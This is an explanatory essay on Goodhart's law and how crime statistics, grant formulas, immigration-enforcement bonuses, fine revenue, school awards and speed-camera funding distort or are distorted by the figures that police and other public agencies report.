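# Goodhart's Law and the Performance Metrics Used to Fund Police and Other Public Agencies

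## Goodhart's law and how crime statistics are made

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistic tends to become a worse guide once people use it to control something. The British economist Charles Goodhart made it in 1975 about monetary policy, and social scientists have since applied it to schools, hospitals, universities and police forces. Police statistics are an obvious place to look for the effect because the police produce most of the numbers themselves. Governments use counts of crimes and arrests to decide how much money a force should get, and police chiefs use the same counts to decide whom to promote.

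### Three versions of the law

Central banks could not control inflation directly, so in the early 1970s they began to set targets for an intermediate measure they could manage, the money supply. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom could explain some of this, but Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdown was usually worst for the measure a country had targeted. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls telling a conference in Sydney that any regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it more or less as a joke, based only on "some limited empirical observation".

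The Bank of England's economists had found a stable relationship between a broad measure of money and income, and the Bank cited this as one argument for lifting direct limits on lending in 1971. Banks then competed for deposits by offering better interest rates, until some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed. Broad money grew far faster than income, and the relationship broke down. Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to this competition, which required no cheating, while his critics blamed loose monetary policy.

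Goodhart also points out that authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may do nothing when they notice that the people they regulate are manipulating the result. Later versions of the law usually leave this out. A government that has promised less crime has the same incentive to ignore manipulation when the crime figures fall.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate government programmes, noted the problem independently, as Manheim observes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018). Campbell may well have been first, since he presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974. The paper itself dates from December 1976 and was reprinted as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (2011). Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the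 number, and the more likely the number will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

His police examples, taken from a 1966 book by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, illustrate both claims. Some American departments judged themselves by the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved, and came under heavy pressure when it was low. Officers could inflate the rate by not recording a complaint, or by recording it only after the case was solved. Campbell thought this was hard to check because nobody else kept a record of the complaints. The pressure also distorted plea bargaining. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more of the department's unsolved burglaries, since each confession raised the clearance rate. Skolnick believed that many of these burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed. If so,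 the burglars with the most crimes on paper were getting the lightest sentences, and the police had stopped looking for the people who really committed those burglaries.

Campbell also called crime rates in general "very corruptible indicators". He thought changes in them often reflected changes in what the police were doing, and that President Nixon's crackdown on crime had mainly changed how officers recorded offences. His claim about the crackdown rests largely on the Washington figures of the time.

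Campbell's less well-known comparison from Chicago bears more directly on funding. Officials there protected the vote count with elaborate safeguards and the census with very few, yet people trusted the census and distrusted the vote totals. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had always tried to corrupt them, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. On this view, a statistic's past accuracy is weak evidence that it will stay accurate once funding depends on it, since it may have been accurate because nothing depended on it. Campbell was cautious about these claims, calling his evidence "predominantly anecdotal" and offering his laws "at least for the U.S. scene".

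The wording that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was talking about examination performance, according to FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law*. She worried that examiners learn less from marks about the differences between students once everyone expects high marks. Campbell had said much the same about achievement tests, which he considered useful under normal teaching and misleading once the scores became the purpose of the teaching.

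These three statements make different claims, and it matters which one a critic of police targets has in mind. Goodhart described a relationship between two quantities that stops holding. Campbell described people under pressure, and only he claimed that the service itself gets worse along with the number. Strathern's sentence covers any measure and says that it stops being good, with no allowance for degree. Taken literally, that is too strong. If officers distort a burglary count by five per cent, it becomes a worse measure, but it may still distinguish a town where burglary has halved from one where it has doubled. Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's "the more" do allow for degree, which matters because a funder needs to know how much worse the number gets and how fast.

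### Goals, metrics and four ways they come apart

Four terms make these cases easier to compare. The *goal* is what somebody wants, such as less burglary, and nobody can observe it directly. The *metric* is the number used in its place, such as the count of burglaries in police records. The *funder* is the government or other body that acts on the metric, by moving money or by hiring and firing. The *agency* is the body that the funder measures and pays. Pressure passes down through the people in an agency, because the chief answers to the funder, district commanders answer to the chief, and patrol officers answer to their commanders. Any of them may have their own reasons for wanting the number to change.

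*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and a metric, caused by optimizing for the metric. It calls the funder the "regulator" and the agency the "agent." It sorts these effects into four forms, which Garrabrant first proposed in December 2017. The paper is meant to apply to public policy and economic regulation, as well as to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend.

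- *Regressional Goodhart.* A funder that picks out the agencies with the best scores also picks out the ones whose measurement errors happened to run in their favour. Their real results will therefore tend to fall short of their scores.
- *Extremal Goodhart.* A link between metric and goal that holds over the ordinary range may fail at values far outside it. If a force's recorded robberies usually rise and fall with real robberies by a few per cent, that is poor grounds for believing a drop of 80 per cent in one year.
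- *Causal Goodhart.* Someone acts on the metric, or on one of the things that produce it, and the action breaks the link with the goal. Extra patrols in a district will turn up more drug offences, for example, so the count rises even if the amount of dealing stays the same.
- *Adversarial Goodhart.* People with aims of their own exploit the metric. A commander whose promotion depends on the robbery count can write robberies up as thefts.

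The first form requires only an imperfect metric, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of metric avoids it. The last form often works through one of the others, since a person who wants to game a number needs a way to do it. They admit that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed. That mismatch seems acceptable because the scheme separates bad luck from dishonesty, which call for quite different remedies.

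### From a crime to a number

A single burglary can show where these effects enter crime statistics. Someone forces the door of a flat while the tenant is at work and steals a laptop. Whether this happens depends on the burglar, the lock, the neighbours, the local economy and, to some extent, the police.

Next, the tenant has to decide whether to report the crime. They may want a crime number for an insurance claim, or may think the police will do nothing. The agency has some influence over this decision, because people report less to a force they distrust or cannot reach by telephone. Reporting also varies a great deal by type of crime. Sparrow (2015), in *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization*, a paper for American police chiefs, says reporting rates are particularly low for household theft, rape and other sexual assaults, crimes against 12- to 17-year-olds, violence in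 schools, and crimes by someone the victim knows well.

An officer then decides whether to record a crime, and may not record one because they doubt the story or want to avoid the paperwork. Even after a report is in the system, a supervisor can close it on the ground that no crime took place, which American police call unfounding. Unfounding is sometimes correct, as when the tenant finds the laptop under the bed.

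The offence also needs a category. Legislation and national recording rules define burglary, but an officer at the flat applies the definition, and a reviewer may change the category. If the intruder had broken the door and taken nothing, one officer might write "attempted burglary" and another "criminal damage". Recording an offence as less serious than the facts support is called downgrading.

The last step in producing crime statistics is to count the offences, and the total depends on which offences the rules include. Suppose an intruder beats a tenant and then takes his laptop. Under the older American summary system, statisticians counted only the most serious offence in such an incident. The newer system accepts up to ten offences per incident, so a department that changes systems can appear to have more crime even if crime has not increased.

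A simple identity ties most of this together:

$$\text{recorded crime} = \text{true crime} \times \text{share reported} \times \text{share recorded}$$

Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries in a year, victims report half of them, and officers record 90 per cent of the reports. The published figure is 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 450. The next year it is 400, a fall of 11 per cent. Any one of three changes could explain the fall on its own: burglaries dropped to about 889, victims reported about 44 per cent of them instead of 50, or officers recorded 80 per cent of the reports instead of 90. A funder that has only the published figure cannot tell which happened. For small changes, the percentage change in recorded crime is roughly the sum of the percentage changes in true crime, the share reported and the share recorded.

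The terms can also move in opposite directions. If victims report 30 per cent of 1,000 domestic assaults and officers record nine tenths of those reports, the count is 270. A campaign then persuades more victims to come forward. If reporting rises to 45 per cent while assaults fall to 800, the count rises by a fifth, to 324, even though assaults have fallen by a fifth. Sparrow argues that a good campaign against crimes that usually stay hidden, such as bribery and crimes within the family, often increases reports at first, so pressure to lower the numbers works against it. He also describes the opposite case, in which reported crime drops fast because the public has given up on the police and stopped calling.

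The identity is true by definition, but it must be applied carefully. For a single category, "share recorded" has to mean the share recorded in that category, because downgrading a burglary to criminal damage lowers the burglary count and raises the damage count without changing the total. For offences such as drug dealing, which have no victim to report them, the "share reported" is the share that officers discover, which depends on where the chief sends them. False reports, and crimes that belong in other categories, would need their own terms.

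The agency carries out much of the process that produces a crime statistic. Offenders and victims determine the first two steps, with some influence from the police. Officers and their supervisors decide what to record and how to classify it, and the agency's own records staff usually do the first count. A funder sees only the final number, which comes from the agency it is judging.

### The national figures and the surveys that check them

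In the United States, the FBI compiles national crime figures from data that local departments submit. Its current system, the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), collects data from 15,000 agencies, according to Castellano (2026) in *Journalists and Researchers*. The FBI sets definitions and checks submissions, but its staff do not go to the scene of reported burglaries.

Crime recording is more centralised in England and Wales, where the Home Office, the interior ministry, writes the counting rules for all police forces. The Office for National Statistics publishes the results as "police recorded crime". Since 2002 a national standard has required officers to record an incident as a crime if, on the balance of probabilities, the facts as reported amount to one and there is no credible evidence to the contrary. The rule is meant to narrow officers' discretion over what to record,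 but it still depends on officers following it.

Victimisation surveys measure crime without relying on police records. Interviewers ask a large sample of the public what crimes they have suffered and whether they told the police. The United States has the National Crime Victimization Survey, and England and Wales have a similar survey. The answers provide estimates of true crime and the share reported to police, which an analyst can compare with the police count to work out the share of reported crimes that police record. In 2015 Sparrow put victimisation at two to three times the level of reported crime, which implies that the share reported multiplied by the share recorded was between a third and a half.

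Surveys also have gaps. They omit murders because the victims cannot be interviewed, they mostly miss crimes against businesses, and respondents forget crimes or get the dates wrong. The worst limitation for questions about funding is sample size. A national survey is usually large enough to check a national trend, but it reaches too few people in most towns to show whether one department reports its figures honestly.

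Police figures and survey results both showed a sharp fall in violent crime in the United States in 2025. IANS's *US violent crime posts record fall* (2026) reports that the FBI's violent crime rate had its largest yearly fall in nearly nine decades, and ABC News' *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* (2026) reports that homicides fell by 18.1 per cent. CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* (2026) reports that, in preliminary survey results, the rate of violent victimisation fell by about 25 per cent, which the Justice Department called the largest decline since 1973. The survey does not rely on police records, and homicides are much harder to leave out of those records than thefts, so by far the most likely explanation is that violent crime really did fall nationally. It is still quite possible that some departments manipulated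 their figures that year.

### CompStat

Crime counts had existed for decades before the New York Police Department built a management system, CompStat, around them in 1994. Analysts gathered recent crime figures for each precinct, and at regular meetings senior officers questioned precinct commanders in front of their colleagues about which crimes were increasing and what they were doing about it. Commanders who had no good answer could lose their posts. Many other departments copied the method.

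A commander can use a map of last week's robberies to decide where to send officers this week, and the figures only have to be roughly right for that purpose. But commanders' superiors also judged them by the same figures, and Sparrow describes the early New York model as having an "almost single-minded focus" on reducing reported crime. He found in 2015 that many departments still relied on a short list of indicators: serious crimes reported, clearance rates, response times, and tallies of arrests, citations and stops. Falling crime reports carried the most weight because they were the closest available measure of results.

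Sparrow accepts reported crime as one of the numbers a chief looks at, but he objects to relentless pressure to lower it without equal pressure to keep the records accurate. He thinks this encourages officers to suppress reports and misclassify crimes. Assistant Commissioner Ronald Wilhelmy of the New York department raised a different concern in an internal strategy document of November 2013, which Sparrow quotes. Wilhelmy wrote that CompStat had ignored the department's other core functions and failed to measure "what may be our highest priority: public satisfaction".

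## How public money follows performance figures

When a New York officer records a robbery, it counts against the precinct commander at the next CompStat meeting. A year or two later, it can also bring the city a little more federal money, because the leading federal grant for local criminal justice goes partly to places that report more violent crime. The commander therefore has an incentive to keep the robbery out of the figures, while the city has, in principle, a financial incentive to report it.

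Police figures affect money and careers by at least five routes, and they do not all push the same way.

| Route | Figure that matters | Direction of the pressure | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need formula | Recorded violent crime | Up | City or state government |
| Performance award | Share of assigned people found | Up | The police agency |
| Money the police raise | Fines, fees and seized property | Up | The agency or its city |
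| Budget hearing | Whatever supports the request | Either way | The agency |
| Promotion and dismissal | Recorded crime | Down | Individual commanders |

Governments also use schemes similar to performance awards outside policing. Under payment by results, for example, a government pays a provider for each success. In food aid, the federal government penalizes states that make too many errors.

### Need formulas and the price of a violent crime

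A need formula gives more money to places with more measured need. The argument for it is that a city with more robberies has more work for its police, but the formula relies on that city's own police to count the robberies.

The main American example is the Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant, usually called JAG, which Congress created in 2005 by merging two older programmes. *Justice Assistance Grant (JAG) Program, 2024* (Remrey, 2025) describes the four steps the Bureau of Justice Statistics used to divide $270.3 million for the 2024 fiscal year.

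1. The bureau splits the fund in half. It shares out one half by each state's proportion of the nation's violent crime over three years, and the other half by population.
2. Every state gets at least 0.25 per cent of the fund, which was $675,636 in 2024. A state whose initial share falls below that gets the minimum and nothing more. The other states get the minimum plus a share of what remains, again half by violent crime and half by population.
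3. The state government keeps 60 per cent, and 40 per cent goes to local governments.
4. The bureau divides the local money according to each place's average number of violent crimes over three years. Population plays no part here. If a place's share comes to less than $10,000, the money goes to the state to redistribute.

"Violent crime" in this rule means murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. If an officer records an aggravated assault as a simple assault, it isn't counted in the formula.

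New York State accounted for 5.47 per cent of violent crime and 5.83 per cent of population among the states still in the calculation at the second step. That earned it about $6.4 million for crime and $6.8 million for people, and with the minimum added it received $13.8 million. The local share was $5,538,259. A city's award is then

$$\text{award} = P \times \frac{c}{C}$$

where $P$ is the state's local money, $c$ is the city's three-year average of violent crimes, and $C$ is the sum of those averages across the state. In New York $C$ was 72,064.30, so each crime in a city's average brought in $76.85. Albany averaged 873.33 violent crimes a year, which made it eligible for $67,117.

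Now suppose Albany's police had recorded one more aggravated assault in one of those three years. The average would rise by a third of a crime and the award by about $25. The assault would normally stay in the average for three annual awards, so if nothing else changed it would be worth about $76 in all. That is slightly less than $76.85 because the extra assault also raises $C$:

$$\text{value of one more crime} \approx \frac{P}{C}\left(1 - \frac{c}{C}\right)$$

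The correction hardly matters for Albany but matters a lot for New York City, whose award of about $4.0 million was already about 72 per cent of the state's local money. Most of the city's gain from one more violent crime would come out of its own share, leaving a net gain of about $21 over three years. The whole award is less than 0.1 per cent of the city's police spending, which is more than $5 billion a year.

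Funding per recorded violent crime was $61.57 in Tennessee and $366.14 in Maine. The figure is higher in states with little crime because they still receive money for their population and the guaranteed minimum. These sums look too small to make a police chief want to record more violent crime.

The $10,000 threshold creates one exception. A New York town with 390 violent crimes over three years would have averaged 130 a year and earned about $9,990, all of which would have gone to the state. With 391, it would have earned about $10,016 and could have applied for the money directly. One more assault could therefore be worth about $10,000 to a town, less whatever the state would have passed back to it. But a town could hardly plan for this, because the number of crimes needed to reach $10,000 depends on that year's appropriation and every other town's crime count, and can't be calculated until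 the counts are in.

A place needs three years of figures from the past ten to qualify, and if its police report nothing for a year, the bureau uses an older year instead. A city where violent crime has fallen sharply could therefore get a larger award by not reporting the fall. Many departments did stop reporting for a time after January 2021, when the FBI moved to its new system, but Remrey attributes this to the difficulty of the change. In 2021, twelve states, including New York, had too few departments reporting for the FBI to make a reliable state estimate. The bureau therefore based the states' shares on figures for 2018 to 2020, and was still using them for 2024. While it does so, the crimes police record today cannot change a state's share, but they can still change how local governments divide the local money.

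Remrey gives no evidence that any department has recorded more violent crime to win a larger award, but the report is about how the awards are calculated, so the lack of evidence does not show that none has. Any effect would probably be small at $76 a crime. A researcher could look for one by comparing similar towns in states where a violent crime brings in very different sums, and checking police records against hospital admissions for assault.

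The rule has not changed in substance since then. According to *BJS Releases Report on 2025 Justice Assistance Grant Award Calculations* (2026), population and reported violent crime still determined the 2025 awards, which the Office of Justice Programs (2026) put at nearly $290 million.

Much larger sums now depend on conditions unrelated to crime counts. Anderson (2026), in *The DOJ is doling out local police grants*, reports that the Justice Department was offering cities and police departments more than a billion dollars if they cooperated with federal immigration enforcement. A city cannot improve its chances of getting this money by reclassifying assaults, though it can argue about whether it has cooperated.

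### Paying local police for immigration enforcement

Section 287(g) of American immigration law lets Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people, delegate some of its powers to local officers. For a long time ICE mainly tracked how many agencies had joined. *Immigration Enforcement* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that ICE had met its goal of expanding the programme but had no measures of the programme's performance.

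ICE began offering much more money, and a performance bonus, on 1 October 2025. According to Senator Graham's office (2025), ICE would repay the full salary and benefits of each trained officer, along with overtime of up to 25 per cent of salary. It would also pay quarterly awards for finding people ICE had named and for general assistance. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, set the awards at $1,000 per eligible officer for a success rate of 90 per cent or more, $750 for 80 to 89 per cent, $500 for 70 to 79 per cent, and nothing below 70 per cent.

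OPB's *ICE is giving local police big money to help with immigration enforcement* (2026) compares this to a bounty hunter system. The comparison is partly right, but a bounty hunter earns more for each extra capture, whereas these bands appear to depend on the percentage of people on ICE's list that an agency finds. A department with ten eligible officers and ten names for the quarter would get $10,000 for finding nine of them, $7,500 for eight, $5,000 for seven and nothing for six. Finding a hundred people who are not on the list would not change the percentage, though it might count as general assistance. The result also depends heavily on the list. If ICE gives one department ten current addresses and another department ten old ones, the first will look far better for the same effort.

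The bonus is also small compared with the money for joining. FWD.us, a group that campaigns for immigration reform, analyzed ICE's payment ledger in *New Data Reveals ICE Has Set Aside $257 Million*. It found that agencies received $100,000 to start, plus $7,500 for each officer they signed up. The ten-officer department would get $175,000 before it had found anyone, and at most $40,000 a year in bonuses. At least four agencies received a first payment larger than their annual budget.

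Payments in Texas suggest that the money tracks results only loosely. Hinkle, Barer and colleagues (2026) report in *A Texas Police Department Got $100K After a Single Immigration Arrest* that one small suburban department received $100,000 after one arrest. Another Texas agency, a sheriff's office, recorded 54 arrests between January and early July, most of them for minor traffic and vehicle violations, and received more than $205,000, or about $3,800 per arrest. Officials who recommended the programme to their councils repeatedly described it as a financial boon. By mid-September, 429 Texas agencies had signed agreements.

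So the strongest financial pressure is to enrol more agencies and officers, and enrolment has risen fast. In *Force Multiplied*, also for FWD.us, Silveira and Rose (2026) estimate that ICE has deputised more than 29,000 state and local officers, twice as many as in February 2026. Monthly arrests under the programme rose from 301 in January 2025 to 3,388 in January 2026, then fell to 2,630 in February, according to NOTUS's *Trump to Supercharge Local Police Immigration Enforcement With $1.6 Billion*. It is hard to credit the bonus with much of this increase, because enrolment was rising fast over the same period and the administration was separately pressing its own agents for more arrests.

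The terms seem to have stayed broadly the same since they took effect. In May 2026, OPB found that the department was still advertising the start-up money, salary payments and bonuses for success in finding people.

### Money the police raise themselves

A police department can also bring in money without asking a funder. Officers write traffic tickets, courts add fees, and in many states police can seize property they suspect is linked to crime, often without a conviction. This last practice is called civil asset forfeiture. Tickets and seizures then bring in income, and their number is also a measure of police activity.

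Ferguson, Missouri, is the best-known case of policing for revenue. *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service* (Goldstein, Sances and You, 2020) reports that a Justice Department investigation found the desire to raise money for the city was a key driver of police behavior there. One city is not enough to establish how common such policing is, or whether the need for money causes it.

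Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok (2019), in *To Serve and Collect*, tried to answer both questions with a national sample. They used differences in whether local governments were running deficits and in how much of the proceeds of forfeiture states let police keep. A link between deficits and arrests would prove little by itself, since a recession can cause a deficit and raise crime in the same year. But if recessions were the whole explanation, arrests should rise with deficits whether or not the police could keep what they seized.

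Makowsky and colleagues found that where officials could more easily keep the money, arrests of Black and Hispanic people for drugs, drunk driving and prostitution rose with local deficits, as did the related seizures of property. These arrests would appeal to a city short of cash because, the researchers also found, revenue from fines and forfeitures grew faster with drug arrests than with arrests for violent crime, and faster with drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people than with those of white people.

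States choose their own forfeiture laws, so those that let police keep the proceeds may differ in other ways that affect how police respond to hard times. Still, the increase was in arrests that can bring in money, and it occurred where police could most easily keep that money. Another difference between the states would have to explain both facts, so revenue is the more plausible explanation. Because the number of drug arrests may rise when a city runs short of money, it is a poor guide to how much drug enforcement the city needs.

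Goldstein and colleagues found that police solved violent and property crimes at significantly lower rates in cities that got a larger share of their revenue from fees, fines and forfeitures. The result for violent crime was clearer in smaller cities, where officers tend not to specialise and the same officer may both write speeding tickets and investigate robberies. This fits the idea that raising revenue leaves officers less time to investigate crimes.

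The effect may be large. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service*, the study covers 5,935 municipal governments and associates a 1 per cent increase in revenue from fines and fees with a fall of 6.1 percentage points in the share of violent crimes solved. The 1 per cent probably means a rise of one percentage point in the share of a city's revenue that comes from fines and fees, say from 2 per cent to 3 per cent, since 1 per cent more dollars could hardly have such an effect. Even on that reading, the effect is surprisingly big.

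One objection is that poor cities may both rely on fees and have weak police departments, without one causing the other. In an earlier version of the paper, Goldstein and colleagues report that the result for violent crime held up under several methods, including instrumental variables, which tries to isolate differences in fee revenue unrelated to anything else that affects how many crimes police solve. This helps answer the objection, but the instrumental variables result depends on the assumption that those differences really are unrelated. Another problem is that departments can inflate the clearance rate, as Skolnick found decades ago.

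Letting police or towns keep fines is not always harmful. *Policing for Profit*, a study of traffic enforcement in Saskatchewan, Canada, starts from a model in which patrol officers work harder when their town keeps more of the fine revenue, and drivers respond by driving more safely. The number of tickets could then go up or down, because officers are looking harder but have fewer offences to find. If so, the incentive that produced abuses in Ferguson could prevent crashes elsewhere, and a funder could not tell from the number of tickets which was happening. Accident figures would be more useful, and the study uses them alongside the ticket data.

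### Budget hearings and careers

Budget hearings don't use a formula to turn crime figures into funding. A police chief can cite rising crime to ask for more officers, or falling crime to argue that the money is working and legislators shouldn't cut it. If cities do hire more officers when crime rises, a simple comparison of police numbers and crime rates can make police look useless or even harmful, so economists have to allow for this when they measure whether police reduce crime.

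Since either argument can work, the hearing gives a chief more reason to have persuasive figures than to have high or low ones. Agencies bring plenty of data. *Testimony of Joseph Popcun, PhD, Executive Deputy Commissioner* (Popcun, 2026), given in February 2026 on New York's criminal justice budget, opens with the smartwatch he had started wearing to track his health.

Elected officials more clearly prefer low crime figures, because voters like to hear that crime has fallen. Fortune (2026) describes politicians of both parties taking credit for the drop in 2025. Democratic mayors credited their own policies. Republicans credited National Guard deployments and immigration operations, though many of them had called the previous year's decrease unreliable. Crime fell similarly in cities without a surge of troops or federal agents. The mayor, who may plan to campaign on the figures, usually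 chooses the police chief.

The police chief decides which commanders to promote, and a department that uses CompStat judges them largely by reported crime. A promotion brings a higher salary and usually a larger pension, so commanders have a personal financial interest in keeping reported crime low.

### Which pressure is stronger

A city can get more JAG money when its police record more violent crime, but a commander who wants a promotion needs them to record less. These pressures do not simply cancel out, because they fall on different people. The grant goes to the city government, but the commander supervises the officers who write and classify the reports.

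Suppose Albany's police downgraded one in ten violent crimes every year. Once all three years in the average reflected this, the city would lose about $6,600 from its annual JAG award. Its recorded violent crime would also have dropped by 10 per cent, giving the mayor good publicity and the commander a strong case for promotion. The commander would benefit within weeks or months, but the grant would shrink slightly a year or more later, and the finance office would have no easy way of knowing why.

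On these numbers, the pressure to record less crime is almost certainly much stronger than the pressure to record more, at least in an American department that manages by crime figures. JAG gives departments no incentive to record more burglaries or car thefts, because its formula ignores property crime. The balance could shift if a formula based on recorded crime controlled most of a force's budget, as a national police funding formula like England's could in principle do, or if a department didn't use CompStat and its chief needed to justify hiring.

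## Random error in the figures: regressional Goodhart

Even if every officer recorded crime honestly and no commander cared about promotion, the districts with the best figures would usually be doing worse than their figures suggest, because most would also have been lucky. This is regressional Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider the most fundamental of their four forms.

### How much of a reported fall to believe

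Their model has one line:

$$M = G + \text{noise}$$

Let $G$ be the change over a year in a district's underlying level of crime, and $M$ the change in its recorded crime. Noise is everything else that affects $M$, such as a prolific burglar moving across the district boundary, or a few more victims than usual not calling the police. Assume that the noise averages zero and is independent of $G$.

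The funder sees $M$ and wants the best guess at $G$. The best straight-line guess has a slope equal to the covariance of $G$ and $M$ divided by the variance of $M$ (variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread). Since the noise is unrelated to $G$, that covariance is just the variance of $G$, while the variance of $M$ is the variance of $G$ plus the variance of the noise. So

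$$E[G \mid M] = \text{mean} + k\,(M - \text{mean}), \qquad k = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

where the mean is the average change across all districts. If $G$ and the noise both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the formula is exact.

Suppose true changes in crime have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across districts, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points. Then $k$ is 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2. If crime was flat on average, a district that reports a 20 per cent fall has an expected true fall of only 4 per cent, and the chance that its crime actually rose is nearly one in five. If crime fell by 5 per cent on average, the expected true fall is 5 + 0.2 × 15, or 8 per cent.

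The assumption that noise is unrelated to the goal can fail. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it and allow a covariance, $c$, between the two. The same algebra then gives

$$k = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G) + c}{\operatorname{Var}(G) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise}) + 2c}$$

Suppose the districts that reduce crime most also win more trust, so more of their victims report crimes. If the correlation between true changes and noise is −0.5, $c$ is −25 and $k$ is zero. The recorded change would then be useless as a guide to the true change, even though nobody had done anything wrong.

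### Small districts at both ends of the table

Chance alone produces a lot of noise in a small count. If crimes happen independently of one another, the standard deviation of a yearly count is roughly its square root, which is about 14 (7 per cent) for a count of 200 and 100 (1 per cent) for a count of 10,000. A change between two years includes the random error of both, which raises these percentages to 10 and 1.4. A district with 200 crimes a year would therefore have the 10 points of noise in the example above even if its records were perfect. Real noise is larger because crimes come in clusters; one burglar, for example, may commit twenty.

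For the district with 10,000 crimes, $k$ is about 0.93, so a reported fall of 20 per cent implies a true fall of about 18.5 per cent. But a district of that size will hardly ever report so large a fall. If true changes average zero and have the same spread in small and large districts, about 9 per cent of the small ones will report a fall of more than 15 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent of the large ones. The same is true of rises. A funder that rewards the biggest falls and punishes the biggest rises will therefore focus almost entirely on small districts, and large districts will have little reason to compete for the reward.

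### School awards that went to small schools

American states began to pay for test scores around 2000, which gave economists good data on the problem. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *Volatility in School Test Scores*, analysed the results of nearly 300,000 pupils in North Carolina. The average American elementary school had only 68 pupils in a grade. Each year's intake is in effect a random draw of local children, so for a school of that size, the variance this adds to its average is the variance among its pupils divided by 68. This added variance is small, but schools also differ from one another much less than their pupils do. The margin of error for a school of typical size therefore ran from about the 25th percentile to the 75th.

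Changes in scores were noisier still. In a companion article, *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, Kane and Staiger looked at how often a school's gains reversed. If scores were pure noise, a lucky year would raise one change and lower the next, giving successive changes a correlation of −0.5. If every change lasted, the correlation would be zero. For fourth-grade maths it was −0.37, which suggests that 74 per cent of the variation in yearly changes was temporary. In the terms used above, $k$ was about 0.26.

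North Carolina gave a banner and a banquet each year to the 25 schools with the largest average gains. Over four years, 27.7 per cent of the smallest tenth of elementary schools made the list at least once, 23 times the rate for the largest tenth, although average gains did not differ significantly by size. The state also sent assistance teams to schools with poor results, and all but one of the elementary schools that received a team were among the smallest 40 per cent.

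California spent nearly $700 million on school incentives in 2001, including bonuses of up to $25,000 for some teachers. To win the main award, a school had to improve overall and within each sizeable racial or economic group of its pupils. Each extra group added another noisy figure that had to meet a target. *Randomly Accountable*, published in Education Next, reports that among the smallest fifth of elementary schools, 47 per cent of those with four or more groups won, against 82 per cent of racially uniform ones. Yet Kane and Staiger found that the diverse schools had improved slightly more. Legislators wrote the rule to help minority pupils, but sampling error alone caused it to direct money away from the schools they attended.

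Congress nearly made a similar mistake nationally. Early versions of the No Child Left Behind Act, the federal school law of 2001, would have exposed schools to sanctions unless they improved every year. North Carolina's scores rose enviably fast in the 1990s, but fewer than 2 per cent of its schools improved in both reading and maths five years in a row. Congress rewrote the rule after analysts pointed out that almost every school in the country would fail it.

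A police precinct with 68 robberies a year is in much the same position as a school with 68 pupils in a grade. Luck alone would give the yearly change in its robbery count a standard deviation of about 17 per cent.

### Speed cameras and regression to the mean

Britain's speed cameras illustrate the effect of choosing places to fund by their worst figures. From April 2000 the Treasury let partnerships of police forces, highway authorities and courts in eight areas recover the cost of cameras from speeding fines, and the government extended the scheme nationally from 2001. In *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, a review for a motoring charity, Allsop (2010) stresses that these partnerships recovered only their audited costs, so they made no profit from extra fines. The refunds ended in March 2007.

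By 2004 the guidelines required a camera site to have had eight injury accidents per kilometre over the previous three years, and at least four fatal or serious ones (Mountain, Hirst and Maher, 2004, *Costing lives or saving lives*). Some roads meet that threshold because they are dangerous, and others because they have had three unlucky years. Accidents on the unlucky roads will fall back towards their usual level with or without a camera, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

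In June 2004 the transport secretary, Alistair Darling, told Parliament that cameras had cut deaths and serious injuries at their sites by 40 per cent (Darling, 2004). He put the benefit at £221 million a year, about four times the cost. He rightly warned MPs not to treat the results for different areas as a league table, because collisions are random events that vary from year to year. The same randomness had inflated his 40 per cent figure, which allowed for the national downward trend but not for regression to the mean.

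Mountain and colleagues tried to remove it for 62 fixed cameras on roads with a 30 mph limit. Their method, empirical Bayes, is the formula for $k$ in another form. They start from the number of accidents, $\mu$, that a statistical model predicts for a road of that type and traffic, and move part of the way towards the number the site actually recorded:

$$\text{expected accidents} = \mu + k\,(\text{recorded} - \mu), \qquad k = \frac{\mu}{\mu + K}$$

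$K$ is larger when roads of the same type are more alike, and was 1.9 in their example. If the model predicts 10 accidents in three years and the site has 20, $k$ is 0.84 and the expected number is 18.4. With the same $K$, if the model predicts 2 and the site has 4, $k$ is 0.51 and the expected number is about 3. So rare, serious accidents could fall by a quarter without a camera at a site chosen for them, while common accidents would fall by only 8 per cent at a site chosen for those.

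Fatal and serious accidents at the 62 sites fell by 34 per cent. Mountain and colleagues attributed 5 percentage points of the fall to the national trend, 18 to regression to the mean and 11 to the cameras. The cameras' estimated effect on these accidents was not statistically significant. Most of their estimated effect on all injury accidents remained after correcting for regression to the mean.

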